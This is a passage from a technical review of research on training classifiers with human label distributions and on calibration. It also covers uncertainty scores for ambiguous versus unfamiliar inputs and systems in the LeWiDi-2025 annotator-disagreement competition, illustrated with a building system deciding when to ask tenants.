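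For the last row of the table, the researchers used the same labels differently. They drew a new hard label from the distribution on each pass through the data, instead of training on the whole distribution at once. The blurry picture would be labeled "cat" in about 60 percent of the passes and "dog" in the others. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show why this works in *Same Target, Different Basins*. The average loss over many draws is 0.6 × (−log q_cat) + 0.4 × (−log q_dog), which is exactly the soft-label loss. Sampling only makes the individual training steps noisier. The variance it adds to the score adjustments is 1 − Σ_k p_k², the disagreement probability, which is 0.48 for the blurry picture and 0 for a picture everyone agrees about.

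They trained a network on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures and tested it on the other 2,000. The loss against human labels was 0.505 with sampled labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. The difference between sampled and soft labels could easily be due to chance. About 0.15 of each figure is the entropy of the human labels, which no model can avoid. If the same amount applies to VGG, soft labels reduced its avoidable loss from about 0.39 to 0.19.

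As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the distributions so that each picture had the labels of another one. Accuracy fell to 12 percent, and they conclude that a network needs each picture's own distribution. But shuffling also gives most pictures of cats the labels of something else, so any classifier would fail. The category averages are a better test because they keep the correct category and remove only what is particular to the picture.

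They also simulated smaller numbers of annotators by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per picture. Sampled labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons, though none of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With five votes, the loss was 0.560 for sampled labels and 0.586 for soft labels. One explanation is that a soft label computed from five votes is a poor estimate of what people in general think, and a network trained directly on it learns some of the error. But the advantage persisted at 50 votes, about as many as in the full data, so a shortage of votes is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

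### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for soft labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. This is reasonable with 100 annotators, but a handful give only a noisy estimate of how a larger group would answer, even if no single answer is correct.

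They compared soft and hard labels on three collections. One had 3,113 pairs of sentences, with 100 labels each for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Another had 3,700 texts that an average of 6.7 people had rated for politeness. The third had 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, which they chose to cover the range from agreement to disagreement. They kept a large pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

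Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from people's labels by 32 percent on the pictures (from 0.596 to 0.406), 13 percent on the sentence pairs and 16 percent on the politeness ratings. These reductions average 20 percent, although the paper gives the average as 32 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.8 to 55.3 percent on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the pictures or the politeness ratings.

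A hard-label model can do badly in such a comparison merely because it is overconfident. Temperature scaling, a much easier fix, divides all of a trained model's scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. Dividing by 2, for example, turns a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. The model doesn't need retraining, and the number can be chosen using ordinary majority labels, without any record of disagreement.

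Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the benefit of soft labels can come from recalibration. Five people had rated each of the 9,553 Instagram comments they used as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1 percent. The researchers trained one model on the label distributions and an otherwise identical model on the majority labels.

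They scored the models with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual shares, where lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 for an actual split of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Five raters are a small sample, so even a model that predicted the population's split perfectly would score about 0.069. Besides temperature scaling, they tried a formula with 12 adjustable numbers that converts a model's three probabilities into three new ones.

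| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| The same, with the formula fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same, with the formula fitted to label distributions | 0.144 |
| Trained on label distributions, no recalibration | 0.155 |
| Trained on label distributions, with the formula fitted to them | 0.137 |

Recalibration cuts the majority-trained model's error from 0.294 to 0.144, and retraining on distributions improves on that by only 0.007. Without recalibration, the benefit of training on distributions seems much larger, since it cuts the error almost in half, from 0.294 to 0.155. The recalibration formula works almost as well (0.146) when the researchers fit it to one label per comment. As with sampled labels, the reason is much the same: over thousands of comments, single labels contain the same average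 information as full distributions.

Singh and colleagues did not recalibrate their hard-label models, so overconfidence could explain much of their improvement in KL divergence too. It could also explain much of the lower loss that Peterson and colleagues found on unfamiliar pictures. Overconfidence can't explain their gains in accuracy, because temperature scaling never changes which category has the highest probability.

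The result was less clear on two other collections. Bisharat and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and the best possible score. Temperature scaling closed 63 percent of the gap for ratings of irony but only 27 percent for ratings of abuse in conversations with chatbots. Training on distributions raised these figures to 67 and 32 percent. Temperature scaling provided most of the improvement in both collections, but for abuse the best model was still far from the best possible score.

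Recalibration can also fail because the network has discarded the information needed to predict how much people disagree. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, considers a network that has learned only what it needs to choose the most likely answer. Suppose 51 percent of people would call one picture a cat and 99 percent would call another a cat. "Cat" is the best single answer for both, so the network may represent them identically. If it does, and both kinds of picture are equally common, the best it can do is predict a 0.75 probability of "cat" for each. The average KL divergence from people's labels is then 0.19, and no later adjustment can reduce it.

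Real networks usually keep more information than this, but *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports a partial loss of this kind for pictures from CIFAR-S, whose annotators gave probabilities for their one or two most likely answers. Late in training, networks trained on soft labels had high confidence on pictures that people found clear and low confidence on those they found ambiguous. This pattern was much weaker in networks trained on the majority answers.

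### Finding the items that divide people

A system that decides when to ask needs predictions that rank the most contested items first, and a good Brier score doesn't guarantee that. With two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change the ranking. It divides every gap between the two scores by the same number, so the predictions closest to an even split remain the closest. With three or more answers the ranking can change, but the temperature is a single number for the whole collection, so it adds no information about any particular item. Soft labels can help a system choose what to ask about only if they improve the ranking.

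On CIFAR-10H, training on soft labels brought models' uncertainty closer to human disagreement. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a rank correlation between predicted and human entropy of 0.29 with majority labels and 0.39 with soft labels. Singh and colleagues, who used linear correlation, reported an increase from 0.35 to 0.49 on their selection of pictures and from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs. These are real improvements, but the paper overstates them when it claims that soft-label models are uncertain "precisely where humans are".

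For cyberbullying, however, soft labels made almost no difference. The rank correlation was 0.117 for the model that Bisharat and colleagues trained on distributions and 0.116 for a standard classifier trained on majority labels. The model's entropy detected contested comments with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Recalibration increased the correlation only to 0.143.

Some of the conflict probably comes from the small number of raters. Five people drawn from a population that splits 60 to 40 will be unanimous about 9 percent of the time and split four to one about 34 percent of the time, so even an excellent predictor would have a low correlation with the measured entropy. The study also left out 1,757 comments on which no severity level had the most votes, including some of the most divisive. But soft labels improved the correlation by 24 percent on the politeness ratings,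 which also had few raters. Perhaps ratings of an insult's severity depend more on who is judging than ratings of politeness do.

Bisharat and colleagues also tested whether knowing the disagreement would help a platform choose which comments to send to human moderators. When they sent the 30 percent of comments on which the model was least confident, the model classified 77.0 percent of the rest correctly. When they instead sent those on which the raters had actually disagreed most, it classified 75.0 percent correctly. They recommend choosing comments by the model's confidence and showing moderators the predicted distribution. That is good advice for a platform that wants its automatic decisions to match the majority, but a system that defers because people disagree has a different aim. If three of five tenants would accept a camera in the kitchen, such a system should defer rather than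 install the camera, even if it predicts the majority correctly.

Training on soft labels also doesn't stop a network's uncertainty from rising on unfamiliar pictures. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used the entropy of their soft-label network's predictions to distinguish pictures of house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, with an AUROC of 0.85. People usually agree on how to read a house number, but it fits none of the network's ten categories. A system that asked whenever this entropy was high would therefore ask about many pictures only because they were unfamiliar.

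## Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images: the two signals compared

A classifier's entropy can be high just because a picture is unfamiliar, as with the house numbers. Several groups have therefore tested the same scores on both ambiguous and unfamiliar pictures. They mostly used scores that were not trained on human disagreement, so their results show how well a novelty score predicts that disagreement.

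### A distance and a confidence

Many novelty scores for pictures come from an ordinary classifier. The classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then turns the features into a probability for each category.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from the average features of the nearest category. In its squared form, it is

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

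Here e(x) is the picture's features, and μ_c is the average features of the training pictures in category c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary and whether they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more if that feature normally varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture 2 units from the average on only the first feature has D = 4/4 = 1, but one 2 units away on only the second has D = 4/0.25 = 16.

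The maximum softmax probability is the confidence score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested:

S(x) = max_c p(c|x)

The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, then S is 0.6 and the novelty score, 1 − S, is 0.4.

If the classifier's probabilities matched the shares of people who would give each answer, 1 − S would be the share who disagree with the most common answer. A classifier can learn something about these shares even when each picture has only one person's label. If many similar pictures are labeled sometimes "cat" and sometimes "dog", their labels work much like the sampled labels in the CIFAR-10H experiments. Confidence can therefore weakly predict disagreement, even though it counts as a novelty score. The Mahalanobis distance lacks this advantage, because an ambiguous picture gets a high distance only if its features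 are unusual.

### What the scores miss

Neither score measures newness directly, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows how each can fail. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had learned only enough features to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs share those features with cats.

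The same could happen in the office building. If the system has learned only to sort requests into heating, cleaning and supplies, a request to buy a camera for the kitchen may have nearly the same features as a request to buy a kettle. The camera request would then get a low novelty score, even though the tenants have never judged anything like it.

Larger networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. To estimate the best result that any feature-based score could achieve, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and new pictures. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of new categories was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. The Mahalanobis distance also wasted much of the available information. Using only the most relevant features improved its AUROC by more than 10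 points on average. But finding those features required examples of the new pictures, which don't exist for an unprecedented option, and the best features for one new collection made the score worse on others.

Confidence measures only how sure the classifier is of its choice among the categories it knows, so it can be low on familiar pictures and high on new ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, show things from more than one category, and human annotators have given them several valid labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these photographs than about others, and confidence-based scores separated them from pictures of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also often confident about new pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, confidence-based scores missed more than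 60 percent of the new ones on average. On text, the miss rates were above 90 percent for two new collections of sentence pairs.

Failing to detect new data is not always harmful. One of those text collections uses the same task as the training data, deciding whether one sentence implies another, so a classifier might be confident and correct on it. Low confidence on photographs with several valid labels is a defect in a novelty detector, but it would help a system that looks for contested items.

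### Eighteen methods against human labels

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* measured how well uncertainty scores follow human disagreement. The researchers reimplemented nineteen methods, from a single ordinary classifier to ensembles of several networks, and ran eighteen of them on ImageNet. They trained the methods on ImageNet's usual labels, not on disagreement.

One test was to separate clean ImageNet photographs from versions corrupted by, for example, noise or blur, at the second of five severity levels. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method the researchers had tuned on exactly those corruptions, and its advantage disappeared at the third level. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which is based on a similar idea, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675.

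Another test compared each score with how much several annotators disagreed about each photograph, measured by the entropy of their labels. Nearly all of the methods had a rank correlation with this entropy between 0.37 and 0.46, but the Mahalanobis distance, which was the best score for finding corrupted pictures, was uncorrelated with it.

A correlation of about 0.4 is useful but modest. If both quantities followed a bell curve, correlations from 0.37 to 0.46 would mean that a score ranks the more contested of two photographs higher about 63 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because many of the methods can produce a single score in up to fourteen ways and the researchers reported the best one for each task. The version of a method that best matched human disagreement may therefore differ from the one that best detected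 corruption.

The benchmark also tested the scores on increasingly corrupted images, but only on how well they predicted the classifier's own mistakes. On ImageNet, the AUROC for this task hardly changed, even at the highest severity, where the classifier was right less than a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Neither result shows whether the scores still followed human disagreement, because the corrupted images had no human labels. People probably disagree more about a photograph of a cat when it is covered in heavy noise, and a score could predict the classifier's mistakes well without rising in line with that disagreement.

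The methods also ranked differently on the two collections. On nine of the thirteen tasks, their rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. A developer would therefore have to test scores on data from the intended use before choosing one.

### Pictures made to be ambiguous

Ordinary test sets contain few clearly ambiguous pictures. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined 300 of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They chose the images on which a classifier's predictions had the highest entropy, but judged only 18 potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were clear digits that the classifier had failed to recognize. If a system had asked people about all 300, 94 percent of its questions would have been about images that were not ambiguous.

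They therefore generated ambiguous pictures with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of one network that compresses a picture into a short code, in this case two numbers, and another that rebuilds the picture from the code. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on only two categories, such as 0 and 7, so that no third digit appears between them.
2. During training, use another network, the discriminator, to push the codes into two separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0).
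3. Choose points between the clusters and rebuild pictures from them, which often combine features of both digits.
4. Use the discriminator's estimates for the two categories, rescaled to add up to 1, as the picture's label distribution.
5. Keep a picture for testing only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, as 0.6 and 0.4 do.

Weiss and colleagues did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small gray pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. They used the discriminator to measure how ambiguous each picture was, instead of asking a group of people. They looked at 300 generated pictures for each collection and considered only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid. The clothing pictures were less natural, and most were overlays of two items, such as a shoe and a bag. In some, one item was so dominant that most people would see only that item.

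They then tested sixteen detectors on four kinds of pictures: ambiguous, adversarial (altered to mislead the classifier), corrupted, and invalid (such as a shirt given to a classifier of digits). Each detector had to separate one kind at a time from ordinary test pictures. The classifiers had trained on both ordinary and generated ambiguous pictures, so only the ambiguous kind was familiar among the four. The table gives AUROCs for four of the detectors, with digits first and clothing second.

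| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.90 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder's rebuilding error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

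Twelve of the sixteen detectors use the classifier's predictions, and their AUROCs for ambiguous digits ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The other four, which look for unusual features or pictures, scored between 0.17 and 0.62. These four were generally better at finding unfamiliar pictures, but the autoencoder did so in only one direction. It found clothing among digits almost perfectly but could not find digits among clothing, perhaps because a network that can rebuild a detailed shoe can also rebuild a simple digit.

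The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing. By this measure, an ambiguous digit was more typical than an ordinary one in about 69 percent of pairs. This may be because generated pictures vary less than real handwriting. A system that relied on this distance would ask about ambiguous pictures less often than about clear ones.

Low confidence, on the other hand, could mean that an image is either ambiguous or unfamiliar. The maximum softmax probability was also much better than guessing at finding invalid pictures, so a system that used it would also ask about some shirts, even though people would agree on them.

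The confidence-based detectors had an advantage because their classifiers had already trained on ambiguous pictures. Weiss and colleagues also trained classifiers on ordinary pictures alone, so the ambiguous test pictures were new to them. They checked how often a classifier's two most likely answers were the two categories that the picture combined.

| Collection | Training pictures | Correct pair | Entropy, ambiguous pictures | Entropy, ordinary pictures |
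|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ordinary and ambiguous | 95% | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Digits | ordinary only | 32% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Clothing | ordinary and ambiguous | 87% | 1.33 | 0.35 |
| Clothing | ordinary only | 14% | 1.05 | 0.33 |

Classifiers trained without ambiguous pictures were still much less certain about ambiguous pictures than about ordinary ones, but they usually failed to identify which two answers were plausible. They did better than random guessing, which would pick the correct pair about 2 percent of the time. Their higher entropy might be enough for a system that only has to decide whether to ask, but not for one that has to tell people what they are likely to disagree about. It is also unclear whether ambiguity caused the higher entropy, since these pictures were unlike any that the classifiers had trained on.

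### Can one model provide both signals?

An ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, appears to offer a way to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. If every network says that a picture could equally well be a cat or a dog, the picture is probably ambiguous. If the networks are each certain but give different answers, they probably lack knowledge. A standard formula divides the ensemble's total uncertainty accordingly:

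H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

H is entropy. The first term on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, which measures how much the networks differ from one another, estimates epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

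In practice, the two signals are much harder to separate. When *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* applied the formula to methods on ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so networks get less training on them. Using a different way of dividing the uncertainty, the paper estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45.

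de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a correlation between the estimates doesn't prove that they are wrong. If ambiguous pictures really are the ones that networks know least about, two correct estimates will rise and fall together. They instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly changing some of the training labels should raise only the aleatoric one. They measured the size of each change by the loss of accuracy it caused, and calculated how strongly each estimate was correlated with it.

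They trained ensembles of three networks on ImageNet. The epistemic estimate behaved as intended, with a correlation of about 0.97 when the amount of data changed and only 0.015 when the labels did. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of nearly 1 when the labels changed, but also 0.95 in absolute value when the amount of data changed. This corrects the earlier benchmark in one respect, by showing that the epistemic estimate can be almost unaffected by label changes. But the aleatoric estimate is the one that would be useful for predicting disagreement, and it depended heavily on the amount of training data.

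The correction rests on limited evidence. The ImageNet correlations come from a single run with four amounts of data and four levels of label noise, and they concern averages over many pictures. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good results for a whole dataset do not guarantee good estimates for individual pictures, which a system needs when it decides whether to ask. The result also depends on how the networks were trained. When De Jong and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, the two estimates were almost completely mixed up.

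A test with new categories pointed to a similar problem. The researchers left one category out of the training data and checked whether each estimate could detect images from that category. They expected the aleatoric estimate to do no better than guessing, since the networks had learned nothing about ambiguity in that category. For ensembles on CIFAR-10, however, its AUROC was 0.69, almost the same as the epistemic estimate's 0.70. A system that treated high aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of disagreement would ask about many things just because they were new.

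Epistemic uncertainty is also a flawed sign of newness, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a model using epistemic uncertainty became worse at detecting new things when it had more training data. Similarly, another ten years of thermostat readings could lower the building system's uncertainty about everything, including the kitchen camera.

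### Is human disagreement the right yardstick?

De Jong and colleagues also reject annotator disagreement as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Their example is a collection of faces in which ten people labeled the emotion on each face. People may disagree because the expression is ambiguous or because its identifying features are hard, but not impossible, to find. The second kind of disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge, and no one can tell from the labels how much of the disagreement is of that kind.

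The retinal photographs support this objection, since many of the doctors' disagreements arose when some of them overlooked a tiny lesion. The ImageNet labels have a related problem, because two annotators who name different objects in a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor may not disagree about anything. The correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 therefore show how well the scores followed a mixture of ambiguity, difficulty and crowding in the photographs.

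The cause of disagreement matters less for a system that has to decide whether to ask than for a theory of uncertainty. An estimate that predicts whether people would disagree is useful to the system whatever the cause. The cause becomes important only when the system decides whom to ask.

De Jong and colleagues similarly object to using corrupted pictures to test epistemic uncertainty. Blur makes a picture unlike the training data, but it can also make the picture more ambiguous, and a network may have learned that blur adds ambiguity from blurry pictures in its training set. A detector that finds corrupted pictures may therefore be responding to unfamiliarity, ambiguity or both.

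### Predicting disagreement among models

The best test of a disagreement predictor would be to train it on one collection and then measure actual disagreement on others. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, did this with vision models in place of people. Models can easily process new pictures, so the researchers could measure disagreement on any collection they chose for testing.

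They compared three models: CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions; DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels; and a network trained on labeled pictures from a larger version of ImageNet. For each test picture, every model selected the 50 most similar pictures from the same set of about 1.28 million. The agreement score is the average share of CLIP's selection that the other models also chose:

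A(x) = (1/M) Σ_m |N_CLIP(x) ∩ N_m(x)| / 50

N_m(x) is the set of pictures that model m selected, and M is the number of models compared with CLIP. If one model shares 20 of CLIP's 50 pictures and the other shares 10, the score is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. A lower score means more disagreement.

Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict this score from CLIP's features alone. They trained it only on ImageNet, then applied it unchanged to other pictures. The table shows the linear correlation between predicted and measured agreement.

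| Test pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, new pictures | 0.737 |
| ImageNet-V2, newer collections with the same categories | 0.710 to 0.720 |
| Nine outside datasets | 0.405 to 0.661 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and sculptures | 0.512 |
| ImageNet with noise, levels 1 to 3 | 0.724 to 0.732 |
| ImageNet with noise, level 4 | 0.650 |
| ImageNet with noise, level 5 | 0.394 |

The predictor's correlation averaged 0.56 across the nine outside datasets. It was highest on aircraft and lowest on satellite images, but well above zero on all of them. The predictor's ability to predict disagreement, learned on ImageNet, clearly extended to other material, although less reliably.

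The collapse at the highest noise level has at least two possible explanations. Ma and colleagues suggest that heavy noise pushes a picture's features beyond the range the predictor learned from. In three examples with increasing noise, the predictor's error rose from 0.013 to 0.037. But correlation also falls when there is less variation to predict. If severe noise causes the models to disagree about nearly every picture, the remaining differences are small and hard to rank. A system could still do well if the predictor correctly predicted high disagreement throughout, but it would do badly if the predictions drifted toward agreement, and nothing in the predictor's output would reveal the error. A novelty score might have flagged the noisiest pictures, but the study did not include one.

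The study makes it plausible that a predictor of human disagreement could also work on new sources without retraining. However, people are harder to predict than models. The models' measured agreement contained no sampling error or careless answers, and the models based their answers only on the picture.

The predictor had another advantage because its input came from CLIP, one of the models whose disagreement it had to predict. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's features to predict disagreement among three other models, the correlation was 0.578.

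Most importantly, the models disagreed about which pictures are similar. Two tenants can agree about what a kitchen camera is and which devices resemble it, yet disagree about whether to install it. Predicting that disagreement requires knowing what people value, which a picture of the camera doesn't show. The correlations on the nine outside datasets therefore don't estimate how well a predictor would predict disagreement among people.

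## Language tasks: predicting who will disagree in the 2025 shared task

The tenants' answers to earlier questions might show which of them would object to a kitchen camera. Perspectivist models use such answers, or facts about the people who gave them, to predict how each person will judge something new. Fifteen teams entered models of this and other kinds in the third Learning with Disagreements competition (LeWiDi 2025). Every team trained its models on the same judgments of short texts, then predicted the same set of hidden judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition and its results.

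### Four datasets and two tasks

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Possible answers | Items | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (Conversational Sarcasm Corpus) | how sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Irony (MultiPICo) | whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit is ironic, in nine languages | yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase (Par) | how closely two questions from the website Quora match in meaning | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
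| Inference (VariErrNLI) | whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | one or more of the three | 500 | 4 |

Each sarcasm or irony item typically had four to six ratings, from a different subset of a large pool of annotators. The same four people judged all the paraphrase and inference items and wrote a short explanation of each answer. They sometimes disagreed widely. For the pair of questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5.

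The competition had two tasks. In one, a system predicted the label distribution of each item. In the other, it predicted the answer of each annotator who had judged the item.

For sarcasm and paraphrase, the organizers scored predicted distributions with the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance:

W(P, Q) = Σ_k |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F_P(k) is the share of ratings at or below k in distribution P. In one sarcasm item, Steve says "hi" and the other person replies "hi". Four annotators rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If a system predicts an even split over the ratings 1 to 4, its cumulative shares are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the shares are off by 0.25, so the distance is 0.75, equivalent to moving a quarter of the ratings by three points. The winning system's average distance on sarcasm was 0.746, about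 the same as in this example.

The irony and inference labels have no scale, so the organizers used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each label. If two of five annotators call a reply ironic and a system predicts 20 percent, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. To score predictions of each annotator's answer, they used the error rate on these two datasets. On the other two, they divided the distance between the predicted and actual rating by the range of the scale, so a sarcasm rating that is off by one point scores 0.2.

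### Predicting from demographics

*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, and gave it demographic information. The model learns an embedding, a list of eight numbers, for each demographic value, such as an age group or a nationality. It attaches these numbers to its features for the text and passes everything to a linear classifier.

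Because the classifier is linear, it adds up separate contributions, so belonging to an age group changes a person's scores by about the same amount for every text. The model can learn that older annotators see less irony overall, but it can barely learn that they see less of it in one kind of joke. It also can't distinguish two people with the same demographics. The sarcasm data included only age and gender, which Sanghani and colleagues coded as five and three values, so the model could represent at most 15 types of people among 872 annotators.

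Xu, Derricks and colleagues later built a model that sends a text through different subnetworks depending on the annotator's demographics (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*). This lets it learn that a group reacts differently to particular texts, and it did especially well on datasets with high disagreement.

The competition provided mixed evidence on whether demographics improve predictions. Sanghani and colleagues found that demographics generally improved their model, but on irony it did worse with all the available information than with a selection. *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar and Shetty, 2025) reports substantial improvements from adding demographics to an earlier model, but the entry still predicted label distributions worse than the organizers' simple baseline on all three datasets it attempted.

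### Predicting from earlier answers

The two leading teams instead used in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The winning system, Opt-ICL, uses a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe how it predicts one annotator's answer:

1. The prompt starts with a description of the task and the annotator's demographics.
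2. It continues with randomly chosen items the annotator has already judged, and their answers, up to a limit of 3,000 tokens. That leaves room for about 16 irony examples or 29 sarcasm examples.
3. The new item comes last, and the system reads off the probability the model gives to each possible answer.
4. To predict a label distribution, the system averages these probabilities over the annotators who judged the item.

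Sorensen and Choi trained the model first on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's data, always with the annotator's earlier answers in the prompt. When they left only one earlier answer, the error for individual ratings rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrase. The paraphrase error rose this much even though the prompt still contained the annotator's ID number and the model had trained on hundreds of that person's answers. Removing demographics from the prompt made almost no difference to the error.

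The runner-up team, DeMeVa, gave ready-made models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten earlier answers from each annotator, with no further training. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the items most similar to the new one with choosing a set that preserves how often the annotator gave each answer. Choosing similar items worked slightly better for irony, while preserving answer frequencies usually gave better distributions on the other datasets. The team also points out that an annotator may have judged too few items for any of them to be similar to the new one.

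GPT-4o picked up individual annotators' habits. One paraphrase annotator often chose 0 for pairs that the others rated negative, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that person's ratings. But they often predicted unanimous agreement on items that only seemed straightforward. In one example, somebody reminisces online about old rupee coins, and another user asks, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the question ironic.

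### Results against the baselines

The organizers' baseline always predicted the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. The table compares it with Opt-ICL and with twinhter, which came third overall. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Distributions: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Individuals: baseline | Opt-ICL | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.228 |
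| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Twinhter achieved its impressive scores on paraphrase and inference with information that would not exist for a new option. Nguyen and Thin (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, attached to each text the annotator's explanation of their judgment, which nobody can write before judging the item. One annotator explained a paraphrase rating with "The companies are different," which reveals much of the answer.

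Another team, which entered only the inference task, reached a distance of 0.308 without human explanations. It had a language model write 128 explanations for each item and measured how much their meanings varied. The paraphrase and inference test sets had only 50 items each, so small differences between systems mean little.

Irony was the hardest dataset for predicting individuals. Opt-ICL reduced the error rate only from 31.6 to 28.9 percent, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made the task difficult. But the sarcasm dataset had more annotators with fewer ratings each, and Opt-ICL still reduced the error there by about a third, so that can't be the whole explanation. The six-point scale used for sarcasm may reveal more about a person's habits than the yes-or-no answers used for irony.

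The distances for irony distributions are harder to judge because each item had only about five raters, as with the cyberbullying comments. If 30 percent of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 30 percent would still have an average distance of about 0.35, not far below Opt-ICL's 0.422. A system could do better only by using information about the five people who rated the reply.

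PromotionGo predicted how far people would disagree about irony well without using any information about annotators. It scored 0.428, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL, by averaging several models trained on varied and translated versions of the texts, with the Manhattan distance itself as the training error. On sarcasm, Ignatev and colleagues got 0.800 by training RoBERTa directly on label distributions, almost the same as their 0.792 with GPT-4o and ten answers per annotator. Nguyen and Thin's sarcasm model did slightly better without annotator information. They suspect the other version did worse because they had filled in missing demographic data with default values.

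### Does reasoning help?

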